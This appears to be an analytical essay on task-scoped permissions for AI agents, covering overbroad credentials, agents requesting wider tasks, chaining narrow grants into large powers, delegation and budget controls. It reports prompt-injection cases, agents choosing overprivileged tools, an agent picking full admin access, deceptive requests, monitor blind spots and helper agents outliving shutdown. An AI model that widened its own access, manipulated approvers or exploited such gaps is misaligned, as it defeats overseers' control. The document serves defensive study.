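P is the policy the user approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that enforce it. E is everything those controls allow to happen, α describes those effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is what the policy permits. The controls should allow nothing that the policy doesn't permit. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail to anyone. The mail service can check that credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

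Existing credentials can easily grant more access than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user supplies one common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and can use them on every project the user can open. Even if a classifier correctly predicted that the task only needs to read from GitHub, the company could still hand over this token.

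It can also be hard to tell what a tool does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a model that assigns tools to permission categories. The model's choices matched human labels for 69 of 100 unfamiliar tools, a set that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones.

Noyan's claim also depends on an honest task description. An attacker who tampers with the description can gain as much access as the role allows, apart from forbidden combinations. In the fictional company, roles alone leave 72.1% of the weighted exposure in place on average, compared with 15.6% when the whole system works. Successful tampering could therefore undo most of the benefit of task scoping. Noyan has not tested how hard such tampering would be.

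Mellafe Zuvic would rule out such designs because an instruction that corrupts the agent's call could also corrupt any policy that draws on a model's output, even indirectly. This objection is strongest when the agent writes its own policy. Noyan and Sharma et al. both use a separate model to write the policy, and PAuth's model has no access to the web pages and documents where attackers usually plant instructions, though its policy still depends on the text of the task being trustworthy.

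PAuth lets the agent propose changes to that text. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to the third address in a contacts file. PAuth's servers can't verify the address from those words, so the agent may look it up and submit a rewritten task, with the address highlighted for the user to approve. If the agent puts in the wrong address and the user doesn't notice, the servers will enforce it. Sharma and colleagues therefore assume that the user carefully reviews every task.

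When one agent delegates part of its work to another, it writes the task description itself. If a classifier used that description to set the second agent's permissions, the first agent could get the second agent wider access by describing a broader job, up to whatever limit the company had set.

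## Can an agent gain power by asking for broader tasks?

A task-scoped grant stops an agent from going beyond its current task, but the agent may be able to get a broader task by asking for one. The accountant's agent can't open the payroll while it reconciles two ledgers, but it can tell her that the mismatches seem to come from the payroll and ask for access. If she agrees, the agent has gained power without breaking a rule or defeating a check.

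The objection runs as follows:

1. An agent can influence which tasks and permissions people give it.
2. Whoever approves a request can't tell what the task needs from what the agent wants.
3. So the approver grants too much.

The objection's third step needs the extra assumption that people tend to say yes when they are unsure, because an approver who refused every doubtful request would grant too little authority.

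### How an agent can influence its own task

The most direct way for an agent to broaden its authority is to ask for more permission. OpenAI's Codex works by default in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands without using the network. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe an illustrative sample from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions led to such a request. They add that the agent's main job is to finish the user's task, which puts it under pressure to treat the boundary as one more obstacle.

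An agent can behave this way without any interest in power. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, agents chose more powerful tools more often after a weaker one had temporarily failed. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and that an automatic check caught the mismatch.

An agent can also suggest new tasks. After finishing the ledgers, it might tell the accountant that the company seems to have paid three suppliers twice, and offer to look in the payment system. In Silverlock's design, if she agreed, that would start a new task with its own grant. Good human bookkeepers make suggestions like this, so she would miss useful ones if she ignored them all.

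The agent's account of its current task matters too. If it reports that it can't explain forty of the entries without the suppliers' emails, the accountant may not know enough to disagree. *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that decide on requests such as refunds. Several of them gave many more wrongful approvals when the customer made up a fact to supply missing evidence than when the customer argued, pleaded or insulted them. The claims came from simulated customers rather than agents, and one frontier model approved none of them.

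An agent may have a reason to use these channels. Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an agent which follows instructions will, by default, expect to succeed more often when the instructions are easier, so it has an incentive to influence the people who give them. This incentive doesn't always favour broader tasks, since reconciling one ledger is easier than reconciling two. It favours them when extra access makes the job easier, or when the agent has some aim beyond the job.

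The first premise is therefore true of explicit requests, which agents make routinely. It is much less clear whether agents deliberately use proposals and reports to widen their authority. Convenience is enough to explain the overreach in the cases above.

### What the approver can see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge an agent's requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

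Each of 80 volunteers judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events reduced it to 33%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a single statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. People who saw it approved 24%, though the difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance.

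The second premise is too strong. Even with the least informative prompt, people approved 92% of the legitimate requests and 55% of the unsafe ones, so they could partly tell them apart. Better information helped, but the median decision took 33 seconds with the most effective display, compared with 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt.

But the volunteers could find the right answer by reading the full record carefully, because each user had stated a restriction. The accountant may not have that advantage. If she doesn't know whether explaining the forty entries requires the suppliers' emails, she can't find out from an accurate log of the agent's actions.

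Grants that are too narrow make the problem worse. Noyan's grants often left out something the task needed. Agents working under grants like these would have to make many honest requests, and an unnecessary request would be hard to spot among them.

### What people approve

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, describes an August 2026 experiment on how people respond to an agent's requests. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions while it handled email, a trip to the airport and the tidying up afterwards. Eleven were necessary for the participants' assigned goals. The other seven went beyond those goals and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user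 was travelling.

One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

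| Who made the decisions | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions that went ahead | Approval rate when asked about overreaching actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18 | 40% | 40% |
| A model, which referred some to the participant | 44 | 10 | 46% | 46% |
| Rules the participant wrote | 35 | 10.9 | 60% | 67% |

The group that wrote rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Only the 20-point difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

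Participants rarely set permissive rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private data, "never" would not have blocked anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

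Yan can't say why this group approved so many of the requests it saw. Its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had marked "ask", so the groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable. The day was also simulated, so nobody could lose money or privacy.

Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. A traveller may welcome an offer of $12 insurance, and accepting it legitimately widens the task. But this doesn't explain every approval. Before the day began, participants gave their preferences about some of the same actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later wrote a rule that sent the action back to them for a decision, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

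Figures from agent developers also support this. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these requests. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

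Anthropic published this study to support replacing the prompts with its automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with code they care about. Still, 13.6% is so low that the average user could catch several times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

People describe their own behavior more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 48% of whom said they read permission requests carefully. About 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Almost everyone was more willing to grant read-only access, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear bounds, while two-thirds were less willing when a request didn't fit the task. These preferences are sensible, but they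 suggest that an agent seeking more access would do best to ask for a little at a time and relate each request to the job.

People don't treat every question this way, however. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may be rejecting plans for being bad rather than too broad, but they are at least reading them. An agent that must propose a new task may therefore face more scrutiny than one that asks for a single extra permission.

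### Taking the decision away from the agent's account

If the problem is the agent's influence over the approver, one remedy is to have someone else define the task and supply the facts. Silverlock's pre-written templates define the task without the agent. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that the explanation shown to an owner come from records held by the service that issues permissions, because an attacker may control what the agent says.

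Anthropic applies the same idea to its automatic checker. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not what the agent has written about them, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The checker also treats anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It still missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which Claude had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but overestimated what the user's words authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history.

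Even when the request stated the task's scope clearly, Codex's checker approved 22 of 84 out-of-scope actions in one run by Yang and colleagues. It had given 16 of the 22 a low rating for authorisation but approved them because it rated their risk as only medium. Approving such actions is a reasonable way to avoid interruptions, but it could also allow an agent to widen its authority through steps that each seem fairly harmless.

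A fixed ceiling prevents the approver from granting some requests. Noyan's role ceilings work like this, and so does Anthropic's rule that its checker should never approve sending secrets to outsiders. But a ceiling has to allow everything the agent might legitimately do, so an agent that persuaded people to approve everything under the ceiling could undo most of the benefit of task scoping.

The person who wants the job finished must also be unable to raise the ceiling on the agent's authority. Anthropic's users can run a forbidden command by leaving the mode that forbids it, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

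### Making each request harder than the last

Refusing a request achieves little if the agent can keep asking. Suppose a reviewer approves 24% of unsafe requests, as people did with the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and judges each attempt independently. An agent that asks three times then has a 56% chance of at least one approval. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by stopping after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, but then hands the decision to a user who may be in the habit of approving.

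Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, makes larger and more frequent requests meet more resistance. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others within an "envelope" set by its owner, but never a combination that the organisation's ceiling forbids. Each loan has a time limit, which is shorter for more powerful permissions. While the agent holds borrowed permissions, they use up a budget at this rate:

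cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)

Here w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. Suppose the ceiling forbids the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted content, private data and outside communication. Then s is 1.5 for an agent with one of these and 3 for an agent with two, and an agent with two can't get the third, however large its budget. An agent that has read private data is treated as having it for the rest of the session, even after its permission to read it has expired.

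The multiplier h rises with repeated requests:

h = 1 + λ × Σ 2^(−d/T)

The sum covers all the agent's earlier requests, including refused ones. For each request, d is the time since the agent made it, T is the time its effect takes to halve, and λ sets how strong the effect is. Helper agents share the budget and history of the agent that started them, so an agent can't get around the limit by delegating its requests.

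In the paper's worked example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 units a minute. While summarising public reports of software problems, it encounters a planted instruction to collect the user's private code. It then asks to read a new private project each minute. Access to the first uses 3.5 units a minute, but access to eight uses 49.3. The budget can't cover a ninth, so the system refers that request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it. The owner sees one strange request for 22 private projects during a routine summary, instead of 22 small prompts. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses all eight permissions. The ceiling separately stops it from publishing the code.

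Parkinson and colleagues show that over any period, the power of an agent's borrowed permissions multiplied by the time it holds them can't exceed the starting budget plus any refills and any top-ups the owner approves. This limit holds whatever the agent does, provided that every route to the company's systems goes through the service and that withdrawals of permission take effect promptly. The original objection still applies to top-ups, because a persuasive agent can ask the owner for one. The limit also restricts access rather than harm, and an agent needs only seconds of access to copy a secret.

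A patient agent could gain wide access under this scheme. With the example's settings, an agent that borrowed access to one private project for an hour at a time would use at most about 3.3 units a minute, which is less than the refill. It could read all 48 of the user's private projects in two days without interrupting the owner. The proposal also includes a review that suggests adding permissions to the baseline if the agent borrows them often. An agent that wanted permanent access could therefore try to appear to need it, though the owner would have to agree.

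Nobody has yet built the whole system, but *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested one part of it, whether agents choose weaker tools when they can see how powerful each one is. Across eight models and 544 scenarios, this information reduced the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. But on most models, the agents mainly tried the standard tools first and then escalated anyway, so the limits would still need enforcement.

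### When asking is better than taking

Under all these remedies, someone can still approve a request for a broader task. Arbital's page on task-directed AGI lists manipulating the user as a standard problem with having an agent check things with its user. The reason follows from Yudkowsky's argument about incentives. If the user's answer affects whether a plan succeeds, an agent choosing the best plan will also choose the question most likely to get an answer that helps the plan.

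Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed an extreme case in Arbital's comments. Yudkowsky worried that a system designed to win approval would search for a proposal that people would accept by mistake, even one that killed them. Christiano accepted that something could go wrong if a system optimised its plans to avoid objections, but thought a system should never do this. They disagreed about whether a design could rule out such optimisation. Training an agent on jobs that it can finish only with somebody's approval might unintentionally push it to optimise its plans in this way.

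Under task scoping, an agent that seeks more power therefore has to get approval for it. This is an improvement when requests are rare enough for people to read, the facts used to judge them come from somewhere other than the agent, and the approver knows the job well enough to doubt a request. An accountant who has reconciled ledgers for years is much harder to mislead about them than a manager who has never done it. Even if she wrongly approves a request, there is a record of what the agent asked for and when, whereas an agent with standing access to the payroll could open it without asking anyone.

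The advantage is smaller against an agent that is deliberately deceptive. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't need permission. Their reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests.

Scoping can backfire if it produces too many requests. Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, and some turn the prompts off altogether. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. If narrow grants annoy a company's staff into writing such rules, the company would have been safer with somewhat wider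 grants that the staff left in place.

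## Can small grants be chained into large powers?

An agent doesn't have to ask for a broad task if it can get the same authority by combining narrow ones. Suppose a finance team closes each month's accounts with a short program kept in a shared folder. On Monday, an agent gets a grant to edit the program because its dates are in the wrong format. On Tuesday, it gets a grant to start the scheduled job that runs the program. The job has its own permission to change every ledger and the payroll, because closing the month touches almost everything in finance.

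An agent might be allowed to edit a single script on Monday and, on Tuesday, to start a job that runs the script and that staff start every month. If the agent added a line to the script that raises somebody's salary, the job would carry it out. Neither grant mentions the payroll, so someone who compared the two would miss the danger unless they also knew which script the job runs and what the job can change. The agent has authority over the payroll without ever having permission to open it. This matters even if the agent has no plan, since an honest mistake in Monday's edit could affect the payroll just as much.

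### Can anyone tell in advance where a right will end up?

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem in the 1970s. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer system as an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend the right to read it:

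if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file)

Harrison and colleagues' safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that didn't contain it before. They call this a leak. Leaks aren't always bad, because people share files on purpose, so the researchers suggested first removing from the table anyone the owner trusts not to pass the right on. A company could remove the accountant, for instance, and ask whether the remaining users and programs could spread access to the payroll.

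"Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system. The proof constructs a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, and the symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. One right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever will, so none can decide whether an arbitrary protection system is safe.

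Some access systems can still be analysed, though people often take this result to mean that none can. Miller and Shapiro explain in a footnote that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make the question undecidable, but that researchers have proved it decidable for at least three protection systems. Harrison and colleagues had given a similar warning, pointing out that although no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, people can write a grammar for a particular programming language and prove that it is unambiguous.

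Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the question is decidable when every command performs only one operation, although they thought such systems too limited to be of much practical interest. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this case is. The question is also decidable for any real computer, because a real computer can hold only a finite number of objects, but the answer may take far too long to compute. Even if no command can create anything, the time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

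Later work identified some features that make a system hard to analyse. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that Harrison and Ruzzo studied systems in which nobody can delete anything. They found that the question is still undecidable if a command can check for two rights before acting, but decidable if it can check for only one. It is also decidable in one class of systems where a new subject never has more rights than its creator, provided that the types of subject can't create one another in a loop. Attenuation, which capability designers wanted for other reasons, therefore also helps make a system possible to analyse.

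### A model with a quick answer

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, gave a fast test for the take-grant model, which represents a system as a diagram with arrows for rights. As Bishop sets it out, only four rules can change the diagram:

- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that thing has.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it a copy of any of the subject's own rights.
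- Create: a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights.

Suppose a program called Checker reviews an agent's work. Checker can read the payroll, and it has the "take" right over the agent so that it can open whatever the agent has been using. The agent has no rights over Checker or the payroll. It looks as though access could only pass from the agent to Checker, but if the two cooperate, it can also pass the other way:

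| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent creates a folder | Create | The agent has "take" and "grant" over the folder |
| Checker copies the agent's "grant" right over the folder | Take | Checker can give rights to the folder |
| Checker gives the folder its right to read the payroll | Grant | The folder has the right to read the payroll |
| The agent copies that right from the folder | Take | The agent can read the payroll |

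The direction of a "take" or "grant" arrow between two willing subjects therefore doesn't matter. Bishop calls a group of subjects linked by such arrows an island, and every member can get any right that another member has. Certain paths through passive objects, called bridges, connect one island to another. An algorithm can find out whether an agent could ever read the payroll just by looking for a suitable path. This takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, even though subjects can create unlimited new objects.

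The test assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder later found conditions for theft, in which an agent gets a right although nobody who started with it ever grants it. An algorithm can check these conditions in linear time too. In the example, the agent can't steal access to the payroll because nobody has the "take" right over Checker. Checker can therefore protect the payroll by refusing to help. This protection is less reassuring if Checker runs on the same AI model as the agent and the same planted text could mislead both.

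The script example would pass both tests, because no "take" or "grant" arrow connects the agent to the job and the agent never acquires the job's rights. Bishop and Snyder added rules about information to cover cases like this. Under one rule, information can flow from one subject to another if the first can write to a file that the second can read. This rule connects the agent to the job, and since the job runs what it reads, the agent can control the job. But offices have many files that one person writes and another reads, so an analysis that treats every such connection as dangerous will flag most of the company.

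### Chains within a task, between tasks and between agents

The simplest chains form within one task, where an agent combines actions that its grant allows separately. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. The system permitted every individual action, but in 22 of 60 runs the combined disclosures exceeded the limit. Checking each action against the purpose of the task barely helped, as 20 of 60 runs still exceeded the limit. A check that kept a running total of disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a check, so the danger also depends on which model has the grant.

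Task-scoped grants leave room for such chains because they usually last for the whole task. *CreepScope* (2026) measured this by counting one unit for each step that a permission stayed available after its last use. Grants that covered the whole task left 13 units on average, and grants that expired after each step left none. In a small test, the agent was given a planted instruction to send a message using a permission it no longer needed. The message was sent in all nine runs where the permission was still active and in none of the three where it had expired. The agent finished its required work in every run.

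Tasks can be chained only if something carries over from one to the next, such as the edited script that was still there on Tuesday. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) points out that saved files, database entries and queues of scheduled jobs can link one session to the next, often with no record of where their contents came from. Permissions can also carry over. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how eight agents turn a user's approval into a stored rule that can authorise later actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found only a few recent works that deal directly with permissions. Those works include mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for revoking them while the agent works or letting them expire.

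When several agents are involved, one may obtain something sensitive and another may misuse it. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading data from a protected source and a later agent writing it into another application, for example by copying a contact's phone number into calendar notes. Neither agent has to be malicious. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) compare agents with employees, who carry out a certain range of instructions without questioning them. If one agent passes work to a second, which passes part of it to a third, a small misunderstanding can spread because each follows any request that looks acceptable. Helper agents can also keep running after the task ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when someone shuts down a supervising agent, the agents it started may continue unnoticed.

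### Narrowing authority at each handover

The usual safeguard for delegation is attenuation, which means each agent can pass on only part of its authority. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires the purpose of a new grant to fall within that of the original. The new grant can't add any kind of data, operation or destination, and it must allow fewer further handovers, so the chain must eventually end. In the paper's example, an agent summarising confidential contracts creates a helper to format the summary. The helper can transform the text and send it to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the helper receives any work.

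In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the grants it passes on. To verify a grant, the system works back from the last agent to the first. It checks that every signature is valid, that each grant stays within the one before it, and that none has been revoked. It repeats these checks each time instead of reusing an earlier result.

If every handover follows the rule, the last agent can't have more permissions than the first. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this in one line, where Cap(s) is the set of permissions that program s has:

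Cap(sₖ) ⊆ Cap(sₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(s₁)

Surapani and colleagues found that several early proposals converge on this kind of design, but they caution that it is a shared intuition and not yet a consensus.

Cryptography can stop later agents from widening a grant, but it can't correct a first grant that was too wide, and Zhou and Zhang note that a model may have chosen the scope of that first grant. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the most an agent may ever do from what it should be able to do now. If a company suspects that an attacker controls the first agent, the helpers' grants are still valid, so the company needs a separate rule for whether to suspend them.

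Attenuation also applies only to authority that the agent passes on. The finance department had already given the scheduled job its rights, so the agent could follow every delegation rule and still use the job to change the payroll.

### Limiting totals and combinations

A limit on each action doesn't limit the total. An agent that may pay up to $100 at a time can spend $9,900 in a hundred payments of $99. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore gives each session a budget with six ceilings, including limits on cost, irreversible actions and the total damage an agent could do. Whatever an agent has already used also counts against its helpers.

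Suppose the ceiling on damage is 1 and each resource has a rating for how much harm its misuse could cause. If an agent has used 0.6, its helper also starts at 0.6 and can act only on resources rated 0.4 or less. Muruaga proves that the set of resources within reach never grows from one agent to the next. But the proof covers only a single line of delegation. If the agent started two helpers and each kept a separate account, both could use the remaining 0.4 and bring the total to 1.4. Helpers that work side by side need a shared account, which Parkinson and colleagues include in their budget scheme.

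Budgets work best for things that are easy to count, such as money or messages. Even then, the system needs a rule for payment requests that time out but might have gone through. *Agenra* (2026) counts every approved attempt, whatever its outcome. Measuring what an agent has learned or how much influence it has over the accountant is much harder. In the script example, a budget would record only one small edit and one routine job.

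Rules against dangerous combinations can catch chains in which the amounts are small. Noyan recommended enforcing such rules as the agent works but didn't test the idea. Muruaga's system does this by recording each type of action the agent takes and blocking any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Some rules cover longer sequences, because an agent might read a secret, write it to a new file and then send that file to a colleague.

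Muruaga tested the rules on InjecAgent, a public collection of simulated attacks on agents. The full list of forbidden pairs blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% of the attempts succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair. In a second test, on AgentDojo, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model and inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one. Between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded without the rules, depending on the setting, and none succeeded with them.

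The protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by 13.9 percentage points across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. In the test with a compromised model, 18 of the 609 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. The other four succeeded because no rule prohibited reading a file and then deleting it.

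Muruaga also proves that no sequence of approved actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the system checks actions one at a time and the list includes, for each forbidden outcome, a pair of actions that the outcome requires. Someone has to write that list in advance. A rule against editing shared code and then starting a job that runs it would stop the agent in the script example, but only if someone had thought of the rule and the system still had a record of Monday's edit on Tuesday.

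### Separating workspaces and tracing data

A company can break many chains between tasks by giving each task its own workspace. The agent would edit a copy of the script, and the system would delete the workspace when the task ended. The job would keep using the original until somebody reviewed and accepted the change. In the object-capability model, two unconnected workspaces stay separate whatever the agent does.

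But the company wants the corrected script, so the change eventually has to leave the workspace. The protection then depends on the reviewer, who may be tired or may not know what the job can do. Isolation also can't contain an email the agent has already sent or a record it has changed in another company's system.

Tracing where data came from gives reviewers and automatic checks more information. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new one. If the agent writes a report after reading raw invoices, the report inherits the invoices' history, even if the agent copied nothing from them. Before an important action, the monitor compares that history with the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked forbidden and unknown actions for one agent, the share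 of attacks that caused harm fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

A monitor like this could stop the job from running an unreviewed change if it had a record of who edited the script. But it would have to cover every way the agent could affect the job, including through tools that leave no record.

An agent can also pass on information without copying any data. Pandey and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The user is free at the same times in two runs, but the assistant offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but if the assistant always chooses this way, anyone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview.

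A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably can't detect any such leak, however capable its model, because each run on its own follows the rules. When nine language models judged the assistant's actions one by one, eight never objected in 30 trials. The ninth objected in three, and it also objected once to a harmless version. When the models could compare the two runs, eight identified the leak every time, and the other did so in 17 of 30 trials.

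The leak is easier to prevent than to detect. If the part of the system that chooses a slot has no access to the reason the user is busy, its choice can't depend on that reason. This favors task scoping because a narrow grant can withhold information that would be hard for a monitor to protect once the agent had read it.

### What a check has to remember

Most of these defences rely on a record of what happened earlier. Suppose a check considers only the current request and grant. On Tuesday, the agent asks to start the month-end job. The request is identical whether the agent corrected a date in the job's script on Monday or added a line about salaries, so the check must give the same answer in both cases. It can block or allow the job every month, but it can't block it only when the script is dangerous. Making the check more intelligent doesn't solve this, because the current request and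 grant don't show what the agent changed on Monday.

Muruaga's system keeps a record of what happens within a session but starts a new one for the next. When Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another, the system allowed it. To stop this, the company would have to keep the record from one task to the next, which means deciding whom or what the record is about. The obvious choice is the agent, but then the company would again be keeping a record for each agent, much as it did with standing permissions, although this record could only restrict what the agent may do.

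Separate records for each agent still miss some chains. If one agent edits the script and another starts the job, neither agent's record contains both steps. A company could instead keep a record for each person who assigns tasks. This would connect two agents working for the same accountant, but not agents working for different people. Or the company could attach the history to the script itself, as a system for tracing data would, so it wouldn't matter which agent made the edit.

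Checking an agent's actions against a long history also makes the agent less useful. If a rule prevents any agent that has read confidential data from emailing outsiders, an agent that reconciles ledgers every night could never email a supplier again. The company will probably want old entries to expire. But if the check's entries expire after 30 days and the agent's notes last for a year, the agent can read something in January and send it in March. The check has to keep each entry for at least as long as the agent can retain what it read, including in any files the agent leaves behind.

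## Does scoping still bind when the task itself is large?

A task-scoped grant can't be narrower than its task, so it restricts an agent less as the task grows. An agent reconciling two ledgers needs read access to two files for an hour, but one that runs the finance department for a year needs to change every ledger, open the payroll, pay suppliers, file tax returns and write to the bank. Even if it had only the permissions it needed, it would hold most of the department's authority until the year ended.

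A very large task is hardly different from a role. "Run the finance department" describes a position, and authority granted for a year is effectively a standing permission.

In Noyan's experiment, the permissions that agents both needed and received had an average weight of 4.32, compared with 31 for all fifteen permissions. No method could have gone below 4.32 without stopping some of the work, so the most that could be removed was 26.68 of the 31, or 86%. If a year's work needed permissions with a weight of 25, even the best possible method could remove only 6, or 19%.

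A larger task can also restore a motive that expiry had weakened. In the earlier example, expiry cut the value of an illicit credential from 0.59 to 0.09 by removing its benefits on ten later tasks. If the company combines all eleven jobs into one task, the credential lasts through all of them and is worth 0.59 again, even to an agent that cares about nothing beyond its current task.

### Dividing a large job among services

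The obvious response is to break a large task into smaller ones. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposes building powerful AI systems out of specialists that each complete an assigned task with assigned resources and then deliver an answer. In its engineering example, one component discusses requirements with the user and another turns them into a formal specification. Others generate designs, simulate them and score the results. Each component can start every task from the same fixed state, with no memory of earlier tasks. The system still improves, because a "curator" saves good designs in a catalogue that the other components can search.

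Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea to work of any size. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that developers were unlikely to treat all of cancer research as one task for one system to learn. People already divide it into developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money and reviewing rival proposals, while regulators and patients' physicians make their own decisions. AI systems could take over many of these jobs, and none would need the authority to do the others.

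The same approach can greatly reduce the access needed to run a finance department. Suppose a year's work includes running the payroll on 24 days, paying suppliers on 52 and filing tax returns on 10. One agent that holds all three permissions throughout the year has 3 × 365 = 1,095 permission-days. Three services that each hold one permission, only on the days they use it, have 86 in total, which is 92% less. Dividing the work does much less to reduce access that is needed every day, such as permission to read the main ledger.

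Drexler also argued that bounded services would have little reason to seek power. In his view, instrumental convergence applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system whose only goal is to translate a given sentence gains nothing from acquiring resources for the future, and developers who want it to be fast and cheap to run will tend to remove any activity that doesn't help with the translation.

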